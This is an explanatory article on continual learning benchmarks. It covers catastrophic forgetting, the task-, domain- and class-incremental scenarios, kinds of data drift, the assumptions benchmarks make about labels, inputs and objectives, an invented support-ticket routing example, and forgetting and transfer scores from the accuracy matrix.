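# What continual learning benchmarks assume about labels, inputs and objectives

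## How continual learning is tested and what the tests hold fixed

Continual learning is the study of models that keep learning from data that arrives over time. The distribution of the data changes along the way, and the model has little or no access to earlier data. The aim is to learn new material without losing the old. In conventional machine learning, by contrast, a developer has all the training data at the start and usually freezes the model after training. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) lists medical diagnosis, autonomous driving and financial market prediction among the applications that have drawn researchers to the field.

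The chief obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, the rapid loss of an ability when a neural network trains on something else. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) traces it to the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training on task A moves certain weights to values that work for A. Training on task B then moves the same weights to values that work for B, and B's loss (the measure of error that training reduces) does not include error on A. If a developer trains on a mixture of data from both tasks, forgetting does not occur, because the updates reduce error on both. So the network can hold both skills, and forgetting comes from learning them one after the other.

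A network trained on a series of tasks can completely lose its ability to do the earlier ones. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, trained a small network to tell the handwritten digit 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. Without any protection against forgetting, its accuracy on the first two pairs fell to about 50%, which is chance level. Language models forget too. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, trained a small language model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on medical exam questions. Full finetuning and LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only a small set of added weights, both raised the exam score but caused clear drift on two checks of general ability, text prediction and trivia.

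Some of the forgetting that such checks record is temporary. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which a model was finetuned on new facts. Its recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered as training on the same new facts continued, and then declined more slowly. Accuracy measured at the lowest point would suggest that the model had lost the old facts, when it was only temporarily unable to recall them.

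### From a finished dataset to a stream

To measure forgetting, researchers need data that changes over time, and they mostly create it themselves. *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice, which is to divide an existing dataset into tasks and present them in sequence. The stream is the data in the order in which the learner receives it. A natural stream has no boundaries between tasks until someone adds them. A task is a segment of the stream that the experimenter treats as one unit, and the task cut is the choice of where one task ends and the next begins.

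Splitting a dataset into a sequence of tasks is simple enough to automate. *Continuum* (Douillard and Lesort, 2021) presents a software library that takes a dataset and a scenario, which is a rule for dividing the dataset, and returns the sequence of tasks. With two classes per step, the ten digits of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, become five tasks. Lomonaco and Carta (2023), in *Continual Learning Beyond Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Scenarios*, count this ease among the attractions of the approach, since any static classification benchmark can be used. The drawback is that a finished dataset contains a fixed number of examples, all already labeled.

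Split MNIST is the simplest case. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels, and the benchmark divides the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each. Zenke and colleagues took the digits in order, while van de Ven and colleagues shuffled them for each of 20 runs. Van de Ven and colleagues trained the network on each pair for 2,000 steps of 128 images, so it saw each image about 21 times, and the pair did not appear again later in training.

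Split CIFAR-100 divides a dataset of small colour photographs in the same way. The dataset has 100 classes with 500 training images each, and van de Ven and colleagues divided it into ten tasks of ten classes. Protocols with similar names can differ. Zenke and colleagues started with all of CIFAR-10, a related dataset that has ten classes with 5,000 training images each, and followed it with five tasks of ten classes from CIFAR-100.

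In permuted MNIST, every task contains all ten digits, but for each task the experimenter draws one random rearrangement of the pixels and applies it to every image. The labels stay the same, so a scrambled 7 is still labeled 7. A person would see only speckle, but for the fully connected network that Kirkpatrick and colleagues used, each scrambled version was as hard as the original and required a different solution. They gave the network a fixed amount of training on each version and then did not train it on that version again.

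Van de Ven and colleagues wrote in 2022 that Permuted MNIST had fallen out of regular use because researchers found it too artificial. Loke, Quadri and colleagues still used it in 2025, along with a version that rotates the digits, in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, which replicates the earlier work of the same title. Newer benchmarks also build their data streams from static datasets, but use other kinds of data. *DRIFT* (2026), for example, tests learning on graphs (networks of linked items) and replaces sharp task boundaries with gradual transitions.

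When training ends, experimenters test the model on held-out examples from every task. Many also test it after training on each task, and each time record its accuracy on every task in a table called an accuracy matrix.

### Three scenarios

The same sequence of tasks can be much easier or harder depending on what the model has to answer at test time. Van de Ven and colleagues distinguish three scenarios. In task-incremental learning, the model receives the task's identity with each input and only has to choose among that task's possible answers. In domain-incremental learning, the possible answers are the same in every task but the inputs change, and the model does not receive the task's identity. In class-incremental learning, new classes keep arriving, and the model must distinguish between all the classes so far, including those that never appeared together.

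The supplement to *Three types of incremental learning* illustrates the three types with pictures of cats and chickens in one task and dogs and ducks in the next. For a picture of a cat, the task-incremental question is "cat or chicken?", the domain-incremental question is "mammal or bird?", and the class-incremental question is "cat, chicken, dog or duck?".

Most comparisons include replay, which mixes examples from earlier tasks into the training data for the current task. These examples are either stored or produced by a generative model. A stored example keeps the label it had when it was stored.

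Van de Ven and colleagues tested many methods in all three scenarios. The table gives final accuracy in per cent, averaged over all tasks, for four ways of training. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Joint training uses all the data at once and gives a practical upper limit on accuracy.

| Training | Split MNIST, task-incremental | Split MNIST, domain-incremental | Split MNIST, class-incremental | Split CIFAR-100, task-incremental | Split CIFAR-100, domain-incremental | Split CIFAR-100, class-incremental |
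|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| Replay, 100 stored images per class | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

The 19.9% for unprotected class-incremental training on Split MNIST is almost exactly what a network would score if it recognised only the last two digits. EWC barely improves on that, though it comes close to the ceiling in the task-incremental scenario. High task-incremental scores are weak evidence that the problem is nearly solved, because training a separate small network for each task rules out forgetting and scored 99.6% on Split MNIST and 76.8% on Split CIFAR-100. The replay results rely on storing a hundred images per class. That is 1,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training images but 10,000 of CIFAR-100's 50,000,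 so on CIFAR-100 the network keeps a fifth of the training data it was supposed to leave behind.

Research has concentrated on the class-incremental scenario. Lomonaco and Carta searched Google Scholar by keyword in August 2023 and found 2,230 hits for class-incremental learning, compared with 934 for task-incremental and 543 for domain-incremental learning. The counts are rough, but the order is clear enough.

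### What can change, in one notation

The scenarios describe what the model must answer. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (Lesort, Caccia and Rish, 2021) describes how the data changes, using a hidden variable c called the context. The context sets the joint distribution P(x,y|c) of inputs x and labels y, which determines which inputs appear and which labels go with them. While c is constant, the data is a random sample from one distribution, and many benchmarks define a task as a period of constant c. The learner does not observe c, and a task label, if the experimenter supplies one, gives only some information about it.

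The joint distribution factors into two parts:

P(x,y|c) = P(x|c) · P(y|x,c)

The first factor determines which inputs appear, and the second determines which label is correct for a given input. A change in c can alter either factor.

Real concept drift is a change in P(y|x) while P(x) stays the same, so the same inputs now have different correct labels. Lesort and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises diseases from symptoms. When medical researchers revise their terminology to split one disease into two, patients have the same symptoms as before, but the old diagnosis is out of date.

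Virtual drift is a change in the input distribution P(x) that leaves P(y|x) unchanged. It can bring new classes, as when a researcher discovers a species of frog and wants to add it to a classifier without access to the pictures of all the other species. It can also bring new inputs of old classes, which Lesort and colleagues call domain drift. According to *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026), drift is virtual rather than real when all past examples keep their original classification, even if new labels are added. *Streaming Continual Learning for Unified Adaptive Intelligence in Dynamic Environments* (2026) uses a separate term, concept evolution, for the arrival of new classes.

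Drift can be hard to classify in practice. Lesort and colleagues use weather forecasting in a warming climate as their example of domain drift, whereas Lomonaco and Carta list weather under real drift. Either can be right. P(x) has changed if warming only makes hot days more common and a given set of readings still leads to the same weather the next day, but P(y|x) has changed if the same readings now lead to different weather. The classification depends on what the forecaster measures, because leaving a variable out of x can make a stable relation appear to change.

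Criterion drift is a change in the objective while the data stays the same. Lesort and colleagues give an example from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent may switch between a loss for exploring and a loss for exploiting what it has found, and training under one can damage what it learned under the other. Criterion drift and real concept drift both change which behaviour counts as correct. But real concept drift happens in the data, perhaps without notice, while criterion drift follows from a choice about how to train. Lesort and colleagues therefore hold that the learning algorithm should always have information about criterion drift.

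Class-incremental Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-100 contain virtual drift from new classes, and Permuted MNIST contains it from new inputs. None of the three contains real concept drift or criterion drift. Lomonaco and Carta say the field as a whole has worked mostly on virtual drift and accumulating knowledge, and less on adapting to a world that has changed.

### Five assumptions

Lesort and colleagues also list five assumptions that researchers make about how data and objective behave. Concept stationarity means that the designer fixes the set of possible labels at the start. Their example is an urban camera that keeps improving at detecting bicycles as new pictures arrive, while the only labels remain "bicycle" and "no bicycle". Target stationarity means that the correct label of a given input never changes, and they cite the many classification problems in which nobody revises the annotation.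 An organisation can satisfy concept stationarity by keeping the same list of labels and still violate target stationarity by moving inputs from one label to another.

Under the finite world assumption, the possible inputs are fixed and finite, so the learner eventually sees them all. Lesort and colleagues give board games as an example. Noughts and crosses fits the assumption well. A larger game also has a finite number of positions, but far more than any player will visit, so the assumption is useful in practice only when the set of inputs is small enough to exhaust.

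Criterion stationarity means that the objective stays constant, as when a camera on a bicycle keeps the same objective while the street scene changes. Non-backtracking means that a task never returns in training once it is over. Lesort and colleagues find this second assumption in most continual learning benchmarks. They understand its appeal, because a later drop in accuracy on a class that never comes back is easy to interpret as forgetting. But they add that the assumption rarely holds in real settings and that methods should not exploit it.

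| Assumption | Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-100, class-incremental | Permuted MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Concept stationarity | Fails: each task adds classes | Holds: ten digits throughout |
| Target stationarity | Holds: each image keeps its label | Holds: scrambling leaves the label alone |
| Finite world | Holds: 60,000 or 50,000 training images | Holds within a run: 60,000 images for each of a set number of permutations |
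| Criterion stationarity | Holds: accuracy from start to finish | Holds: accuracy from start to finish |
| Non-backtracking | Holds: no class returns to the stream | Holds: no permutation returns to the stream |

These assumptions affect scores. The supplement to *Three types of incremental learning* gives a fairly direct comparison for non-backtracking, using a variant of Split MNIST that moves gradually between pairs of digits and returns to the first pair at the end. Under the class-incremental scenario, an unprotected network scored 43.1% on this variant, against 19.9% on the standard version with the same total number of training steps. Because the transitions also changed, the whole difference can't be attributed to the return of the first pair. Still, 43% is about what one would expect from a network that had recently trained on two of the five pairs.

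Target stationarity enters through the objective itself. In the classical formulation that Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, set out, each task i has its own data distribution D_i and loss L_i, and after k tasks the learner should keep this sum low:

Σ_{i≤k} E_{(x,y)∼D_i}[L_i]

Every old task remains in the sum with its original labels. Suppose the same input has one label in D_1 and another in D_4. A model that receives only the input must give the same answer in both cases, so it cannot reduce both terms to zero, and the objective rewards it for giving the old answer, which is now wrong.

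Other researchers list different assumptions. Hou and colleagues observe that classical methods confine learning to a training stage before deployment, store what the model learns in its parameters, and update those parameters by gradient descent. *LibContinual* (2025), a software library with an accompanying study, identifies three more: unlimited passes over the current task's data, unregulated memory, and tasks whose classes are related in meaning. Some methods performed much worse when the tests removed these conditions. These lists concern the learner and its working conditions, whereas the five assumptions of Lesort and colleagues concern the world the learner faces and the goal it serves. Anyone about to rely on a benchmark can use three of the five to ask whether, in the intended deployment, the correct label of an input can change (target stationarity), the supply of new inputs can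 run out (finite world), or the goal can change (criterion stationarity).

### An invented example: routing support tickets

An imaginary software firm receives 10,000 support tickets a month. A classifier reads each ticket and sends it to one of four queues: Billing, Technical, Accounts, or Retention (for customers who want to leave). Staff record where each ticket should have gone, and the firm updates the classifier on those records at the end of each month. The four queues stay the same all year, so concept stationarity holds. Non-backtracking does not hold, because some kinds of ticket, such as those about forgotten passwords, come back every month.

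In month 4 the firm moves refund requests from Billing to Retention, hoping to persuade some customers to stay. There are 1,000 such requests a month, worded as they were in month 3. The correct label has changed for the same inputs, which makes this real concept drift. Any refund request that the firm stored for replay in months 1 to 3 now has the wrong label, a danger that Lomonaco and Carta mention for real drift in general. A test set from those months also has the old labels, so it would penalize the classifier for following the new policy.

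The firm also releases new products through the year, which bring kinds of ticket that did not exist when the classifier was first trained, such as questions about a mobile app and later about a payment plug-in. Staff sort these tickets into the same four queues. This is domain drift, and the finite world assumption fails because the firm can never say that it has seen every kind of ticket.

In month 8 the firm stops scoring the classifier by accuracy and starts weighting each misrouted ticket by its consequences. Under accuracy, an outage report sent to Billing and an invoice query sent to Accounts count as one error each. Now the outage report may count fifty times as much, because other customers are offline while it waits. The tickets and their correct queues are the same as in month 7, and only the criterion has drifted. The classifier that was best in month 7 may no longer be the best,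 even if it has forgotten nothing.

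## Matching a benchmark to a deployment

Anyone choosing a benchmark should write down what changes in the deployment before looking at benchmarks. Someone who starts from Split CIFAR-100 will look for separate tasks in their own data, because Split CIFAR-100 has them, and may draw boundaries where nothing changes. Six questions cover most of what matters:

1. Can the correct label of an input change?
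2. Can the set of labels change, by addition, splitting or merging?
3. Do old cases return?
4. Is the supply of inputs open?
5. Who can change the objective?
6. What is costly?

The people who run the deployment can answer these questions from its records. For a benchmark, the answers are in the data files, the schedule that sets the order of training, and the scoring code.

### Where to find the answers

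An organisation can check whether correct labels change by asking staff to relabel a few hundred old cases under today's rules. Where the new label differs from the stored one, either the rules changed or someone made a mistake, and dated records of policy decisions should show which. If a benchmark gives each input a single undated label, the correct answer cannot change during the run. Labels do change in some benchmarks for image segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel. Douillard and Lesort describe protocols in which the training labels mark only the current task's classes and assign everything else to the background. A bicycle might then be labelled "background" in the first task and "bicycle" in the third. Lesort and colleagues treat this as real concept drift, although the correct label was always "bicycle" and the first annotation was incomplete.

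Comparing the permitted labels at the start and end of the period makes additions easy to see. Splits and mergers are harder to see, because the boundaries between labels can move even when both lists have the same length and use the same names. Identifying them requires a record of which old labels became which new ones. A benchmark's schedule lists the classes in each task, so it shows additions directly. It can contain a split only if the dataset has labels at two levels of detail, such as "dog" and the separate breeds.

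A returning case may be an identical input, a new input of a familiar kind, or a familiar condition such as driving at night. To compare a deployment with a benchmark, one can list the kinds of case in the deployment and mark the months in which each appears, then check whether any class or condition appears in more than one benchmark task. Class-incremental tests usually forbid such repetition, and *Is Class-Incremental Enough for Continual Learning?* (2021) traces several of their weaknesses to this restriction. Some changes also follow regular cycles. Traffic, for example, varies with the hour and the date, and Lesort and colleagues point out that a learner could use such a pattern to predict the next change. A learner cannot do this on a benchmark with a random task order.

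A developer can check whether the supply of inputs is open by measuring the share of each month's inputs that resemble nothing seen before. The number of inputs does not show this. If the share falls towards zero, the supply is closed for practical purposes. A limited set of situations can also produce endless new inputs. Lesort and colleagues give the example of a robot exploring a building. Once it has visited every room, a developer might reasonably stop training it, even though its camera will go on producing new images.

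How well a benchmark matches a deployment depends partly on the number of training examples, how often the learner may go over them, and where the test examples come from. If the test examples are a random sample from the same period as the training examples, the score is weak evidence of how the learner will perform on later data. Korte and colleagues cite a finding from CLEAR, a benchmark of photographs grouped by period, that this kind of testing inflates measured performance.

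In a deployment, someone such as a department head usually sets the objective, and the evaluator should find out who that is and how often the measure has changed. In a benchmark, the scoring code either applies one formula throughout or switches between formulas. The person who sets the objective can also swap the goal and the limit. Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning*, describe this for models that a company retrains periodically. The developer has to match the accuracy of a model trained from scratch while using as little compute as possible, rather than seek the best accuracy within a compute budget.

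Costs include errors, labeling, storage and computing. How much different errors matter relative to each other can decide whether an update was worth making. Verwimp and colleagues recount an experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues (2021), who updated a language model trained on news from 1969 to 2017 with articles from 2018 and 2019. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, fell by 10% on the two new years and rose by 5% on the earlier ones. If every year counts equally, the update made the model worse, but it would still benefit a newsroom that only needs help with current stories. A benchmark score that is a plain average over tasks gives old and new material equal weight, so the evaluator should ask whether they matter equally in the deployment.

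### Four benchmarks and the ticket router

Permuted MNIST and Split CIFAR-100 are the two artificial examples in the table below. The time-ordered example is CLAD-C, a driving benchmark. According to *Online Analytic Exemplar-Free Continual Learning with Large Models for Imbalanced Autonomous Driving* (2024), its designers took 20,000 labeled images from vehicles in four cities and divided them by capture time into three days and three nights. *AR-TTA* (2023) reports that, to make a classification test, they cut out the objects of six classes, discarded those smaller than 1,024 pixels, and kept the rest in chronological order, so changes in place, weather and time of day shift both the mix of classes and how the objects look.

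The agent example is Database Exploration, one of six tasks in *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) designed for systems built on language models. The system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The table names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. For each question the system may run up to 15 exploratory queries, and its reward is the fraction it leaves unused. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns.

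| Question | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR-100, class-incremental | CLAD-C | Database Exploration | Ticket router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a correct label change? | No | No | No | The right query changes at the migration; the answer need not | Yes: refund requests in month 4 |
| Can the set of labels change? | No: ten digits | Yes: every task adds classes | No: six classes | There is no fixed set of labels | Not this year: four queues |
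| Do old cases return? | Digits do, permutations do not | No | Classes and daylight do | Yes: the same conventions apply to many questions | Yes: password tickets every month |
| Is the supply of inputs open? | No | No | No: the recording ends | No: 40 questions | Yes: new products bring new kinds of ticket |
| Who can change the objective? | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Management, as in month 8 |
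| What is costly? | Any error, equally | Any error, equally | Classification errors | Exploratory queries | Above all, misrouted outage reports |

The migration is the closest match to the firm's new refund policy. It counts as real concept drift if the input is the question alone, because the same question now requires a different query, but not if the input includes the current layout of the database, because the relation between input and query is then unchanged. The migration is also easier to detect, since a query that uses an old table name fails at once. A refund request in month 4 gives no such warning, so the classifier can learn the new policy only from the staff's records.

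None of the four benchmarks matches the ticket router in every row of the table. A mismatch doesn't rule a benchmark out, but it suggests how the scores will be biased. If the benchmark's labels are fixed and the deployment's are not, the scores will favour methods that keep giving old answers. If nothing recurs in the benchmark, the scores will overstate forgetting for a firm whose customers ask about passwords every month. A closed pool of inputs will hide problems with new kinds of ticket, as will equal penalties when a method often misroutes the few tickets that matter most. When two mismatches bias the scores in opposite directions, the table can't show which effect is larger, so the firm can only find out by testing on its own data.

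### What benchmark descriptions leave out

Some facts are missing from benchmark descriptions. Korte and colleagues reviewed 14 benchmarks and training set-ups, from Split MNIST to *Continual Learning Bench*, and recorded which properties each one specified. They call their selection illustrative, and they based some entries on their reading of a description rather than on calculations from the data.

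The benchmarks control access to task identity better than any other property. All of them fix whether the learner receives the task's identity, at which stage, and whether it gets a signal when the task changes. They do not always state these settings explicitly; for Permuted MNIST, a reader has to infer the scenario from the output layer that all tasks share.

Benchmark descriptions explain how the designers formed the tasks, but rarely how similar the tasks are. In Split CIFAR-100, the number of classes per task ranges from 2 to 50 across studies, and the standard random split doesn't specify whether the classes within a task are closely related or unrelated. Experimenters often draw a new grouping for each run, so Split CIFAR-100 results in two papers may come from different task sequences. The breadth of a task is also vague. Korte and colleagues note that researchers use the word "task"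 both for distinguishing two handwritten digits and for an entire instruction-tuning dataset, which teaches a language model to follow requests.

The only quantitative measure of similarity they found comes from Continual World, a benchmark of robot manipulation. Continual World measures how much training a reference agent on each task helps it with every other task. The ticket firm could do the same by training its classifier on one kind of ticket, such as password problems, and measuring how much faster it then learns another, such as questions about the mobile app. The results would be specific to this classifier and might not hold for a different model.

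The review also looked at how quickly the data changes and whether a task's examples arrive together in a block or mixed with those of other tasks. Most of the benchmarks with abrupt changes also present data in blocks, which the learner can go over repeatedly. CLEAR and Wild-Time, another collection of timestamped data, combine blocks with gradual drift, whereas CLAD-C and *Continual Learning Bench* have sudden shifts in a stream that the learner receives one item at a time. No benchmark in the review varies the speed of change on the same stream while keeping the presentation fixed, so if a method does badly on Split MNIST, a reader cannot tell from the score alone whether the abrupt change or the blocked presentation caused it.

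Korte and colleagues want to keep these benchmarks, which take few resources to run, are reproducible and have produced much of the reliable knowledge about forgetting. But they object to how results are generalised. A comparison of two methods on one benchmark shows a difference on that benchmark. To extend the result to another setting, a reader needs to know the value of every property on which the two settings differ.

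### Controlled tests and recorded streams

Lesort and colleagues argue that benchmarks should measure separate abilities, such as coping with new classes or changed labels, rather than resemble use cases, because applications are too varied for each to have its own benchmark. Researchers can then consult the results for the abilities that an application needs. Simple tests work well for this because they isolate one difficulty at a time. Douillard and Lesort defend image classification on similar grounds. With fully labeled pictures, researchers can study forgetting without also dealing with missing labels or the complications of reinforcement learning. Lesort and colleagues accept use cases as demonstrations and as guides to what to measure, but consider their results less valuable than those of a carefully designed benchmark.

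Permuted MNIST shows the advantage of testing abilities separately. Only the pixel order differs between tasks, so if accuracy on the first permutation falls over the run, later training must have caused it. In a recording of street traffic, a drop in accuracy might come from forgetting, but also from darkness, rain or a harder mix of objects. However, a method that does well on tests of separate abilities may not do well in a working system. Lesort and colleagues leave it to future work to estimate how well benchmark results carry over to real situations, and they warn that a method can exploit a benchmark's assumptions and produce misleading scores.

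In *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification*, Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues (2025) think that the standard set-up encourages researchers to evaluate many methods on nothing else and then assume that the conclusions apply elsewhere. They grant that the set-up is reproducible, transparent and simple, but give examples in which familiar methods run into difficulty.

Facial expression recognition is one example. A common description of a face uses 12 groups of muscles, each active or inactive. If every combination is a class, there are 2^12, or 4,096, classes. With 32 groups there would be about 4.3 billion, far more than the number of pictures in any likely dataset. The replay method iCaRL stores examples whose average is close to the average of their class, but most of these classes would have no examples to average.

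Another example is a robot arm that must, for safety, keep its tip on the surface of a sphere. Elastic weight consolidation assumes that a small change in the weights does little harm, but for this arm even a small change may move the tip off the surface.

In a third example, a robot pushes a box whose contents it cannot see. The right place to push depends on the box's centre of mass, which can lie anywhere in a continuous range, so there are no separate tasks to label and no boundary for a detection method to find. Some forgetting is desirable, because a robot that rigidly keeps its old behaviour cannot improve on the boxes it now meets most often.

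The last example comes from the strategy game StarCraft II. Experienced players wall off their base against a particular early attack. Opponents seldom attempt this attack because the wall would defeat it. A memory made up of recorded games would therefore contain few such attacks, so it might not preserve the reason for building the wall.

These arguments are about how methods work and include no measurements. They show that some popular methods depend on discrete classes and tasks, but not how much worse those methods perform without them. How much the arguments matter also depends on the deployment. The ticket router assigns each ticket to one of four queues, so the objection about muscle groups barely applies. It would apply if the firm started attaching a dozen independent tags to each ticket.

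Verwimp and colleagues object instead to the usual limits on memory and the neglect of computing cost. They examined 77 papers from four machine learning conferences held in 2022 and 2023. From each conference, they randomly selected up to 20 papers whose titles contained words such as "continual" or "forgetting". All but three limited the number of stored examples, and most of the 77 stored no raw examples. More than half did not mention computing cost.

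Verwimp and colleagues then compare this with five practical problems: correcting a model's errors, adapting it to a person or a field, learning on small devices, retraining faster, and reinforcement learning. The amount of computation matters in all five, while memory is a hard limit mainly on small devices. They cite a calculation by Prabhu and colleagues that storing ImageNet-1K, a standard image dataset, costs 66 cents a month, while training a model on it once costs $500, as much as 63 years of storage. Privacy is another common reason for storing little data, but they reply that deleting the data does not solve the problem, because someone could recover training examples from the trained model.

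The argument about storage is convincing for the ticket firm. A year's 120,000 tickets, at perhaps two kilobytes each, take up about 240 megabytes, which fits on any laptop, so the firm doesn't need a ranking of methods that may keep only a few hundred old examples. But the survey is narrower than the general claim that benchmarks are unrepresentative, because it counted how papers handle memory and computing, not whether their labels or objectives change. For the general claim, Korte and colleagues cite the paper that introduced CLAD, also led by Verwimp, which concluded that most benchmarks represent extreme rather than typical problems.

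Recorded data has its own problems. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) updated two driving planners (models that choose a car's path) on logs of real journeys. They sorted the logs into seven groups by type of traffic scenario, not by date, so the results don't show the effect of chronological order. The group names are also misleading, because in five of the seven groups, fewer than 5% of the training samples have the scenario type the group is named after.

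Li and colleagues scored the planners in two ways. An open-loop test compares the planned path with the logged path. A closed-loop test lets the planner drive in a simulator, where its mistakes affect what happens next. After the updates, PlanTF's open-loop error was lower in 6 of 12 runs, but its closed-loop scores were worse in all 12. With the other planner, replay beat a method without replay in both runs that used the original order of the groups, but they detected no lead when they reversed the order. They present these reversals as proof that a conclusion can reverse, not as an estimate of how often it does.

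The difference between the two scores points to a basic limit of recorded data, which is that a log contains what followed the driver's actions but not what would have followed the planner's. A simulator has to rely on assumptions about what would have happened. In *ContinualDrive*, the other cars either repeat their recorded movements or follow a simple model of driving. This limit matters less for the ticket firm, since most customers write the same message whatever the classifier did with the previous one. Even so, a customer whose ticket went to the wrong queue may write again, and the only repeat messages in last year's records are those caused by last year's routing.

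Unlike an artificial benchmark, a recorded stream still lets the firm test how a candidate classifier would have handled the changes that occurred, in their actual proportions. But the stream records only one history, so if a product launch and a policy change fell in the same month, the record alone may not be enough to separate their effects.

Asawa and colleagues take an intermediate route. They build each environment themselves and include regularities that the system can discover only through experience. Two or three experts in the field then judge whether the work is realistic. Asawa and colleagues reject the simpler method of combining questions from existing benchmarks, because those questions are independent and a strong model could answer them without learning anything. The experts' approval suggests that a task is realistic, but it does not show that scores on the task predict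 performance at work.

The ticket firm can get a similar mixture by editing its own records. Suppose it takes one year of tickets and makes two versions with different labels for the refund requests. In the first, all 1,000 monthly requests move to Retention in month 4. In the second, they move in four steps of 250, one product line a month, from month 4 to month 7. The firm then trains on each version twice, once with the tickets in order of arrival and once with each month's tickets sorted into blocks by subject. The four runs use the same text but vary the speed of the change and the order of the tickets separately. If the sudden change does more damage than the gradual one only when the tickets come in blocks, a firm that trains on tickets in order of arrival has less reason to phase in its next policy change.

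## Dividing the stream into tasks and scoring the learner

To compare its four runs, the ticket firm has to decide where one task ends and the next begins, and how to turn test results into a score. Either choice can change which method ranks first. Most scores are simple combinations of entries in the accuracy matrix.

### Scores from the accuracy matrix

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, set out the standard version, which has a row and a column for each of the T tasks and includes accuracy on tasks that the learner has not reached yet. The entry R(i,j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. The diagonal entries R(j,j) give the accuracy on each task immediately after training on it, and the entries below the diagonal give the accuracy on older tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato calculate three scores:

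Final average accuracy = (1/T) · Σ_{j=1..T} R(T,j)

Backward transfer = (1/(T−1)) · Σ_{j=1..T−1} [R(T,j) − R(j,j)]

Forward transfer = (1/(T−1)) · Σ_{j=2..T} [R(j−1,j) − b_j]

Final average accuracy is the mean of the last row of R. Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on each earlier task between the end of its own training and the end of the run, so a negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer compares the accuracy on task j just before training on it with b_j, the accuracy of an untrained network. The term "forward transfer" is not used consistently. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses it for R(j,j) − R(j−1,j), the accuracy gained by training on the task itself.

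Backward transfer can't rank methods by itself, because a learner that never learned much has little to forget. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained several systems on 20 tasks of rotated digits, with one pass over the data. A set of small networks, one per task, had a backward transfer of zero and a final average accuracy of 0.56. A larger network with a separate input layer for each task forgot slightly, with a backward transfer of −0.02, but its final average accuracy was 0.76.

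Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, measure forgetting from the learner's best earlier result instead of from the diagonal:

Forgetting on task j = max_{l<T} R(l,j) − R(T,j)

They average this over the T−1 earlier tasks. In their example, accuracy on task 1 is 0.7 after the first task, 0.8 after the second, 0.6 after the third and 0.5 after the fourth. Forgetting is 0.3, measured from the peak of 0.8, whereas backward transfer is a loss of only 0.2, measured from the initial 0.7. This formula also varies between papers. *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (2025) divides by T instead of T−1, which lowers the forgetting score by a third when there are three tasks.

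Chaudhry and colleagues also score the opposite failure, the inability to learn something new, which they call intransigence. They train a reference model on all the data up to task k and subtract the learner's R(k,k) from the reference model's accuracy on task k. A simpler measure, which *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) calls learning accuracy, is the mean of the diagonal of R.

A low entry in the matrix can mean that the model has lost useful internal features, or only that its output layer no longer uses them well. Kim and colleagues trained language models on sequences of 5 to 15 classification tasks and calculated backward transfer in several ways. Forgetting was often severe when measured through the model's own output layer, but close to zero for most models and methods when measured through a probe, a new classifier trained on the network's frozen internal features. Retraining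 only the output layer closed 96–99% of the gap to joint training for methods that used replay or distillation (training a model to match an earlier model's outputs), and about three quarters of the gap for plain fine-tuning. This repair used training data from each task under test, so Kim and colleagues present it as a diagnosis, not a method for deployment. Forgetting at the output layer still affects users of a deployed model, but a developer who finds a large difference between the two measurements may be able to fix the model with little retraining.

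### How much the average counts old tasks

Two invented learners show how final average accuracy can hide a judgement about what matters. Both train on three tasks of equal size.

| After training on | Learner A: task 1 | Learner A: task 2 | Learner A: task 3 | Learner B: task 1 | Learner B: task 2 | Learner B: task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.90 | | | 0.80 | | |
| Task 2 | 0.60 | 0.90 | | 0.78 | 0.75 | |
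| Task 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

| Score | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Final average accuracy | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Backward transfer | −0.35 | −0.03 |
| Learning accuracy | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Final accuracy on task 3 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Learner B wins on the two scores that most papers report, while learner A is better at every task when that task is current. The scores are linked by an identity that follows from their definitions:

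Final average accuracy = learning accuracy + ((T−1)/T) · backward transfer

This gives 0.90 − (2/3)(0.35) = 0.67 for A and 0.75 − (2/3)(0.03) = 0.73 for B. Reporting final average accuracy and backward transfer as separate successes therefore counts retention twice.

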